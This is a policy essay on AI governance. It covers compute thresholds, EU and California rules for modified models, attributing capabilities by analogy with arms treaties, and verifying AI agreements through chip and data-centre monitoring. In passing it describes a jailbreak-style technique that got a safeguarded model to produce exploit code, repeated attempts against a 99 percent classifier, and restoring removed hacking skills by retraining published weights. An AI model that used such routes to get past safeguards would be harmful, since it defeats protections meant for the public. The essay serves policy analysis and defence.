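### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim, who later developed the argument with Leonie Koessler, proposed using compute to identify models that a government should examine more closely, not as a measure of danger by itself. Under this proposal, the findings should determine any further restrictions. Compute suits this purpose because officials can apply the rule before training starts, when a developer can still improve its security. Cloud companies can also check how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model. The cost of complying falls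 mostly on developers that can afford very large training runs.

Heim also argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will generally end up with a weaker model. This is true if methods stay the same, but Anthropic's disclosure shows how much they changed in the two and a half years after Heim wrote. The other advantages remain, since a developer still knows its compute in advance and large clusters of chips are still expensive.

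If the main problem is that the threshold is too high, a government can lower it. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ operations in California as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But at the sixfold annual rate, a tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress.

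David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already too low. In October he warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, unless its competitors' models or its own largest models use far more compute than most Claude models do.

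The worry about small companies is reasonable. At Heim's price, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $12.5 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price is likely to fall. A revenue test like California's would exempt most startups from the heaviest duties, but also any well-funded new laboratory with no sales.

#### Combining tests

The history of the chip rules suggests that it matters a great deal whether a rule joins its tests with "and" or "or". Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by changing one property. California's heaviest duties similarly apply only to developers that also meet a revenue test. If a rule covered any model that either took more than 10²⁵ operations or reached an agreed score on capability tests, a model that reached the score with less compute would still be covered. The EU has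 something close to this, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

Capability tests also have weaknesses. Heim pointed out that benchmarks quickly become outdated, and that a developer can adjust a model's score on a particular test without much changing what the model can do. A government also cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so test results come too late for it to require precautions during training. Kaplan responded by using several measures together. According to oaoage, Anthropic would track a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

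Anthropic's draft bill seems to use both approaches in sequence. Compute determines which models count as frontier models, and the government could then block one only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The second step addresses the danger itself, but it depends on officials' judgment, as does the missile regime's rule about a buyer's intentions.

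#### Research compute

All of these thresholds apply to the compute used to train a particular model. A company also uses chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute deserves more attention. Tadepalli models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, if AI assistance doubles effective labour but the number of research chips stays the same, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). Doubling the research chips too makes progress twice as fast.

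The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on the particular equation. If that conclusion is right, limiting research compute would make training thresholds go out of date more slowly. The limit would apply to a company's total supply of chips for experiments, so the company could not avoid it by splitting the work into many small runs. But inspectors would need a way to tell whether a chip was running experiments or serving customers.

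## Deciding which AI models are the same and what to attribute to them

A compute threshold applies to a model, but developers keep changing their models after the first training run. If a company uses a third as much computation as the original training run to improve a model, a regulator has to decide whether there is now one model or two, and whether it can still rely on tests of the earlier version.

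SALT II and START I dealt with a similar problem by defining types and new types of missile. They also needed attribution rules because two missiles that looked the same could hold different numbers of warheads. Exact copies of an AI model don't raise this problem, since the same weights and software give them the same abilities, but versions with different weights do. Treating a group of related versions as a "type" is an inference from the treaties, which the AI rules below do not mention.

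### How developers make one model from another

In fine-tuning, a developer continues to train an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. This can change every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a more capable teacher model. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and it may share no weights with the teacher.

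Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It takes almost no computation because it involves no further training.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. It compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The study treats any dividing line as a choice for policymakers.

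### The EU's one-third test

Whether the EU treats a changed model as the same model depends on who changes it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities and includes anything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text is more explicit about this than the draft.

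A company cannot use this broad definition to avoid the 10²⁵ threshold by training a model in stages. It must track the model's total compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass the threshold.

An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

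The Commission chose a proportion because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 1 billion weights and 6 × 10²⁰ for one with 100 billion. A fixed limit between those figures would count only the larger model's modification, even though both used the same amount of data.

The new provider mostly has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must assess and reduce that risk.

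The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. That aim is reasonable, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that fine-tuning can raise a model's capabilities with far less compute than the original training took.

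Outside companies could also make a large change in small steps. If one company modifies a model with 25 percent of the original compute and a second company adds another 25 percent, neither exceeds the one-third threshold, though together they have used half the original compute. SALT II prevented this kind of gradual growth in missiles by measuring each version against a fixed baseline.

The test does not seem to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the amendments that began to apply in July, and none of them concerns modified general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office, in its published answers to common questions, explains that responsibility can shift depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the result. The 2025 guidelines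 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The AI Act has a separate test for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. The test is whether an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose, regardless of compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered this test for general-purpose models and found it unsuitable because such models have no single intended purpose.

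### California's running total

California adds up a model's compute without first determining whether later changes have made it a new model. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A developer that passes 10²⁶ operations therefore has a frontier model, whether it does so in one run or in several steps.

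The law does need an identity rule for one purpose, because its duty to publish information before release also covers "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The legislature did not define this phrase but required large developers to explain in their published safety plans how they decide what counts, so two companies could lawfully use different tests. This is rather as if each party to START had written its own definition of a new type, although outsiders can read and criticize the companies' definitions.

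Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, including "frontier model". It must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that the law covers a model.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had a numerical test for when a modified model would count as a new one. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a distinct covered model, and lighter changes would have produced a "derivative".

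### One model family under both rules

Suppose a company trains a base model with 500 billion weights, using 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it for programming takes another 3 × 10²⁵. Someone also trains a student model with 10 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the base model generated.

Training the student takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ operations. The EU also counts the computation used to generate training text that is not public, including any text the developer throws away. At two operations per weight for each token, the teacher needs 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations to write its share of the training text. The student's total is therefore 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, most of them from running the teacher. The EU does not include the 8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher in this total.

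| Model | Total compute | EU, if the original company made it | EU, if an outside company made it | California, if one company did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 × 10²⁵ | Above the 10²⁵ line | Not applicable | Below the 10²⁶ line |
| Programming version | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Same model as the base | Outside company becomes a provider | Above the line |
| Student | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Unclear whether it is a separate model | Separate model, below the line | Below the line |

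If an outside company had made the programming version, it would have used 37.5 percent of the original model's compute, slightly more than a third. But the European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a reported 8 × 10²⁵ could mean a true figure anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.04 × 10²⁶. A third of the true figure would then be between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.5 × 10²⁵, and the compute used for fine-tuning falls within that range.

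California's law has a different problem when an outside company fine-tunes a model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used enough compute to meet the threshold. If one company trained the base model and another fine-tuned it for programming, their combined compute could make the programming version a frontier model even though neither company used 10²⁶ operations itself. Read literally, the law might then apply to neither company. A court could avoid this by attributing the original training to the second company, though the text does not clearly require that.

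The distilled student model is the hardest case for the EU. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make a model hard to delimit, which suggests that a company's own student could count as part of the teacher's lifecycle. But the guidelines also say that a model begins with its large training run, and a student trained from scratch has its own. On that reading, the student is a separate model and falls outside the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designates it.

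The EU rule is stricter about merging, because it counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the merged model. If a company trained two models separately with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each and then merged them, the result would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. California's definition mentions neither merging nor distillation. Merging might qualify as a material modification, but the merging itself would add almost no compute to the total.

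The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty limits training, which avoids the question of whether two models are the same. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a limit of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model and 10²⁴ on new training runs. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, so the invented company could keep its base model, but the fine-tuning would use 300 times the permitted number of operations.

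### What could replace a missile's dimensions

START inspectors could measure a missile's first stage. The comparable measurements for an AI model are the number of weights, their arrangement and the storage they take up, and fine-tuning usually changes none of these. They would still distinguish a small student model from the larger teacher model it was trained to imitate, much as the number of stages distinguished some missiles. Neither the EU nor California specifies a physical or digital marker for identifying a model, so the suggestions here about file codes and combining markers are inferences.

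Inspectors could identify a file exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash changes completely if a single weight changes, but also if the same weights are saved in another format, which Pacchiardi and colleagues list among the changes that cannot affect behaviour. Comparing hashes also doesn't show how much has changed. With LoRA, a developer can keep the additional weights in a separate file, so the original file's hash would stay the same even though the model behaved differently. Inspectors would therefore have to check everything the computer loads.

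Comparing the two sets of weights directly would show how many weights had changed and by how much. Pacchiardi and colleagues include both measurements among their possible proxies for a change in behaviour, along with compute, cost and the amount of data. They stress that researchers would need experiments to connect any of these proxies to behaviour, since some fine-tuning methods achieve more than others with the same compute. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, so equally large changes can have very different effects.

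They prefer to measure behaviour itself, by scoring both models in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences. Suppose a base model scores 60 in each area. One new version gains 3 points in every area, and another gains 12 points in only one. Both are 12 points from the base model. If the regulator used the largest single difference instead, the distances would be 3 and 12.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the sum because it reflects changes in every area and because successive changes in the same direction add up. Five upgrades of 4 points each would put a model 20 points from the original, so a regulator that compared each version with the original would notice gradual growth. But a government worried about one dangerous skill has good reason to use the largest single difference instead, and it would have to test that skill specifically. Otherwise, a model that improved greatly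 only at designing pathogens could count as unchanged.

Average scores can also hide differences between models. The study therefore considers a second measure, which compares the models' answers to individual questions and corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree about 65 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). Two such models that agree on 95 percent of questions have a similarity of 0.86, while two that agree on 70 percent have a similarity of only 0.13, despite having the same scores. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

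High similarity would not prove that one model came from the other, because two good models can learn the same facts separately. Anyone with access to a model can run behavioural tests without seeing its weights, but a company could give testers one version and customers another. Inspectors could use hashes to confirm that the tested version was the one in use, and behavioural tests to decide whether it differed enough from an earlier version to count as new.

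### Three ways to attribute capability

Once a regulator has decided which versions count as the same model, it needs a rule for attributing capabilities to each one. The EU already has a simple attribution rule, which presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. A more detailed rule could assign each version a score.

Suppose a government tests how well models can break into computer systems and controls any version with an attributed score of 60 or more. The invented family now also includes a tutoring version, which the company fine-tuned from the base model for schoolchildren. The table applies three possible rules, which are adaptations of treaty practice rather than existing proposals:

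- Each version's own best result when the company releases it.
- The best result from any version of the same type. The student counts as a separate type.
- The version's own result or a floor based on its training compute, whichever is higher. The floor is 80 percent of the best score by any model with similar compute. If those best scores are 80 for large models and 40 for models like the student, the floors are 64 and 32.

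| Version | Own result | Best of its type | Own result or floor | Best result anyone gets within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52 | 68 | 64 | 66 |
| Programming version | 68 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| Tutoring version | 30 | 68 | 64 | 35 |
| Student | 45 | 45 | 45 | 61 |

Using each version's own test result leaves the tutoring version free of controls, but it misses the base model and the student model, whose users later get more out of them than the testers did. It also gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly. MIRI lists poor elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out what a model can do, among the main difficulties in evaluating current models.

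A country was unlikely to rely on an arrangement of warheads it had never flown, but a user can try a new way of prompting an AI model in private at almost no cost. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than the lack of a flight test was for a missile.

Using the best result of the type corrects the base model's score only after someone has made and tested the programming version. Until then, the base model still counts as 52. The rule also imposes controls on the tutoring version that its own abilities don't justify. This is more unfair if customers can only send it questions through a website, because they can't retrain it for hacking. Anyone who has its weights might be able to, much as a country could put warheads back on a missile.

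A company would also want its strongest version to count as a separate type, so that the high score would not apply to its other products. Countries had a similar incentive under START I, where each new type of missile received its own warhead number. The EU's broad definition of a model would prevent a company from separating its own fine-tuned versions in this way, but perhaps not its student models, which are trained on another model's outputs.

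The compute floor most directly addresses the worry about weak testing, because a developer cannot avoid it by demonstrating less capability in tests. In the example, it controls the base model from the first day. It also wrongly controls the tutoring version, and it misses the student because the student's own compute does not reflect what it learned from the teacher.

START's negotiators could base their 40 percent rule on the physical make-up of missiles. AI models have nothing comparable, and officials would have to update the reference scores often as training methods improved. For student models, they could instead set the minimum score as a share of the teacher model's score.

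Pacchiardi and colleagues outline experiments that could help determine that share. Researchers would take one common method of altering models, vary it systematically across several models, and measure how the capabilities change. For distillation, they would also record the features of the teacher model. If the size or type of alteration predicted the change in capabilities well enough, a regulator could base a threshold on it.

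A right of appeal could reduce the burden on harmless versions. A company can contest the EU's presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but the European Commission places the burden of proof on the company. START had no such appeal against the 40 percent minimum. An appeal would bring back some of the original problem, because the company would again be submitting test results that it wanted to be low. A regulator could ask it to show that independent testers had also tried to retrain the model and failed to restore the skill.

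None of these rules can permanently settle a model's score at release. Under START, neither side could later raise the number of warheads attributed to a missile, and each could keep that promise because it controlled its own missiles. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop others from improving the model. The regulator would have to raise the attributed score when someone demonstrated a better result, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

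## Telling controlled AI systems from permitted ones

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which lets them do more in those fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". In June, Anthropic's documentation for the first such pair stated that both had the same weights.

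Fable's safeguards include classifiers, small AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), they block requests for penetration testing (trial break-ins), code that exploits software flaws, and most biology research. An older Claude model answers those requests instead.

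Under START I, a bomber was exempt from the higher warhead count only if inspectors could distinguish it from the version equipped to carry cruise missiles. Outsiders have much less evidence for telling Fable from Mythos. A customer can send Fable a forbidden request and see whether it is blocked, but this tests only the service that customer is using, not whether Anthropic runs the classifiers on every other copy. Comparing hashes would not help either, because Fable and Mythos have identical weights.

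Anthropic can also change the safeguards without changing the model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic considers the two versions' safeguards equally robust. Users also don't divide neatly into approved and unapproved. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, and Pogorelec notes that some business customers outside the programme can use Mythos through a product that scans code for flaws.

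The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Anyone running a published model can leave out a separate classifier, so Moonshot put the difference in the weights. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training while keeping general programming tasks.

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, K3, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). K3 had solved 33.3 percent of tasks, a new version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Maier explains that much of the hacking ability came from broad training in programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

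| | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the version without cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Where they differ | Safeguards and access | Weights |
| What outsiders can test | Which requests Fable blocks | What the released model can do |
| What they cannot confirm | Whether every copy has the safeguards | What Moonshot removed, or how the other version scored |
| How someone could undo the difference | Anthropic could switch off the classifiers | Anyone with the weights could retrain them |

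### Proposals to build in a difference

The INF Treaty avoided a similar problem by banning every ground-launched missile in its range band, whether nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to tell the two apart. Alan Hickey used the treaty as a case study in a 2024 paper on general-purpose AI models. Such models make civilian systems easy to convert to military use, and make it hard for a rival to tell whether a system is civilian or military. Hickey argued that states should therefore build in differences between the two that others can recognize, a property called distinguishability.

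START's bomber rules seem a better precedent for telling controlled AI systems from permitted ones than the INF Treaty, which mostly removed the need for such distinctions. The two countries could give up a whole class of missiles because the missiles had no civilian use. A ban on a whole class of AI chips would also stop the medical research and office work that depend on them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that a common objection is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

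Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre proposed regulating the physical features of AI-enabled weapons, such as size, weight and payload, instead of their software. If governments feared swarms of small drones, for example, they could ban all armed drones below a certain weight, whether or not the drones could coordinate. Inspectors could check compliance by weighing the drones. START similarly presumed that any new bomber with an area above 310 square metres was a heavy bomber.

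The drawback is that the ban would also cover small drones flown by a person. The method also works only for weapons with a body whose size limits what they can do. Fable and Mythos can run on the same computers, so the only physical features to regulate are those of the chips and buildings.

### What shows from outside a data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. They are identified mainly by their cooling equipment. Satellites might miss smaller data centres.

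A group of chips too small for satellites to detect reliably could still reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 5,000 H100s would take about 58 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the number a satellite can reliably detect.

Sales records and company documents help with smaller sites, although knowing who bought a chip does not show where it is now. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public information, so a government with spies and legal powers should do better.

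Power use shows roughly how much computing a site does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, far below the satellite limit. Electricity meters could detect a steady load of that size but could not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

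Adding network traffic and chip activity improves the results. Software that combines these signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests with cooperative operators. If a data centre ran 1,000 jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it would catch 19 of the training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as something else.

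The same H100 can train a model or run one for customers, so the chip itself gives little indication of its use. The performance figures that export officials use measure a chip's capability rather than its current use. H100s contain counters that record their operations, but engineers built these for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.

None of these signals would distinguish Fable from Mythos. For that, an inspector would have to know which software was running.

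### Methods of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check that the declared uses of AI chips are what the owner claims, and that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to check both. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

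Ansari's study covers 20 hardware-related methods and rates how close each is to use. The table combines five of these methods with the six layers. The last column is partly inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Stated readiness | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | How many chips a customer used, and for how long |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Who the customer is and the stated purpose |
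| Software that recognizes training | Usable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | What kind of work the chips are doing |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | The size and activity of a site |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | The amount of computation |
| Security features that log a chip's activity | Some versions common; unsolved problems for verification | Potentially the model, data and code |
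| Devices that intercept data between chips | Not yet built or tested enough; strongest versions need new hardware | Potentially much of what the chips exchange |
| Power sensors, with trusted chips that repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems | Power use, and potentially the code and data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement | Whatever staff report |
| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple, with precedents | Whatever staff reveal |
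| National intelligence | Precedented | Whatever the agencies can find |

The methods that are ready now reveal little about the model, and those that could identify it would expose its owner's most closely guarded secrets. New START inspections raised a milder version of this problem, which the hosts solved by covering the reentry vehicles. Baker and colleagues propose a digital equivalent in which machines that both sides have vetted would analyse the sensitive data, so the other government could learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model.

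This could produce something close to a visible difference on a bomber. A chip could make a tamper-resistant record showing that it had loaded a particular set of weights together with a particular classifier. The record would be functionally related, in SALT II's sense, because the classifier determines what the system will do for its users. (Baker and colleagues do not discuss Fable or SALT II, so this application is an inference.)

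However, the other side would have to trust the chip, which might come from a rival's supplier. A government could reasonably suspect that the manufacturer had built in a way to falsify the record. Ansari suggests that instead of requiring a chip nobody can tamper with, it would be more achievable to require that tampering leave evidence, as it does with the seals used by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

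### Counting every system as controlled by default

START assumed that a bomber or missile belonged to the controlled version unless its owner showed otherwise. In June 2026 the US government treated Anthropic's models somewhat similarly, though there is no sign that it had START in mind. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government imposed export controls on both, even though only Mythos had reduced safeguards. The controls effectively limited access to US nationals, according to Poireault's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (2026). Moon's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended access for all customers.

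The government imposed the controls because Amazon researchers had reported a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. In response, Anthropic added a classifier that it said blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and government researchers tested the new safeguards (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls after 19 days.

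The burden fell on the developer, the only party that could change the safeguards. But the government did not end up with a rule that separated the two models. It first approved Mythos for use by certain American organizations, so approval depended on who was using the model, and it later lifted the controls on Mythos as well.

A 99 percent success rate is also weaker evidence than a sealed bomb bay. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said that what got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and the company could presumably block users who kept trying.

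#### Who would have to prove what

In an international agreement, a rule that counts chips as training chips by default would work best for large groups of chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, 20,000 for training models and 80,000 for serving customers, and an agreement limits it to 50,000 training chips. All 100,000 would count toward the limit at first. To comply, the country would have to show that at least 50,000 were not for training, which would give it a reason to accept monitoring equipment in the buildings that house them.

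It might also connect the serving chips through slow links, which would hinder training. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on connection speed or delay. An inspector could see and test the cables, so slow links are probably the nearest physical equivalent to a functionally related observable difference. But technicians could replace the cables after the inspection. Slow links would also hinder reinforcement learning less than other kinds of training, because its chips spend much of their time running the model, as they do when serving customers, to generate attempts at a task.

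The rule needs a provision for owners who refuse to cooperate, because otherwise a country could keep its chips out of the count by turning inspectors away. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could presume a violation in such cases, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation.

The default is much harder to apply to a model whose weights are public. START exempted bombers that were not equipped for nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet side had wanted to exempt only those that could not be equipped for them. If AI regulators followed START's rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro could qualify as permitted by scoring below an agreed limit on the day of release, even if someone restored the missing skills a week later. Almost no capable model with public weights would qualify under the Soviet rule.

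The lenient reading was workable under START because refitting a bomber took time and the owner had a limited number of bombers. But someone who has retrained a published model can copy the result to other computers at almost no cost.

The proof would therefore have to come before the weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records a joint test by British and American government institutes around that time. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot set the deadline for publishing the weights 12 days after launch. START gave inspectors 20 days to examine a converted bomber, which is a far simpler object.

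### Whether the problem is manageable

Mauricio Baker has made the most detailed case that AI agreements could be verified. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker concluded that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that arms control had managed before. This would include developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly.

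Baker and colleagues extended this argument in 2025. They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, and they rely on several methods so that one can make up for another's failure. If each of the six layers independently had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 95 percent (1 − 0.6⁶).

That figure assumes that the layers fail independently. Only the three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, and on the same assumption they would together have a 78 percent chance of detection. But whistleblowing and interviews rely on the same staff, so both could fail if a government chose a small, loyal team for a secret project. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it will probably be possible to evade the equipment-based layers until substantial research is done.

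Time is a serious obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. The plan also depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks their dominance is already ending.

Training methods are improving. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,700 in a year and 280 in two years. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could still track new chips and monitor declared sites as the numbers fell, but would lose the ability to find hidden ones. If they are right, the number of chips that escape registration at the start matters a great deal, since those would be the hardest to find later.

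Kimi K3.1 Pro raises a more immediate doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on three simulated computer networks, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in June. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. But Moonshot had released Kimi's weights about a month before the institute published this result on 8 December. The restriction was therefore useful for only about five months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking skill.
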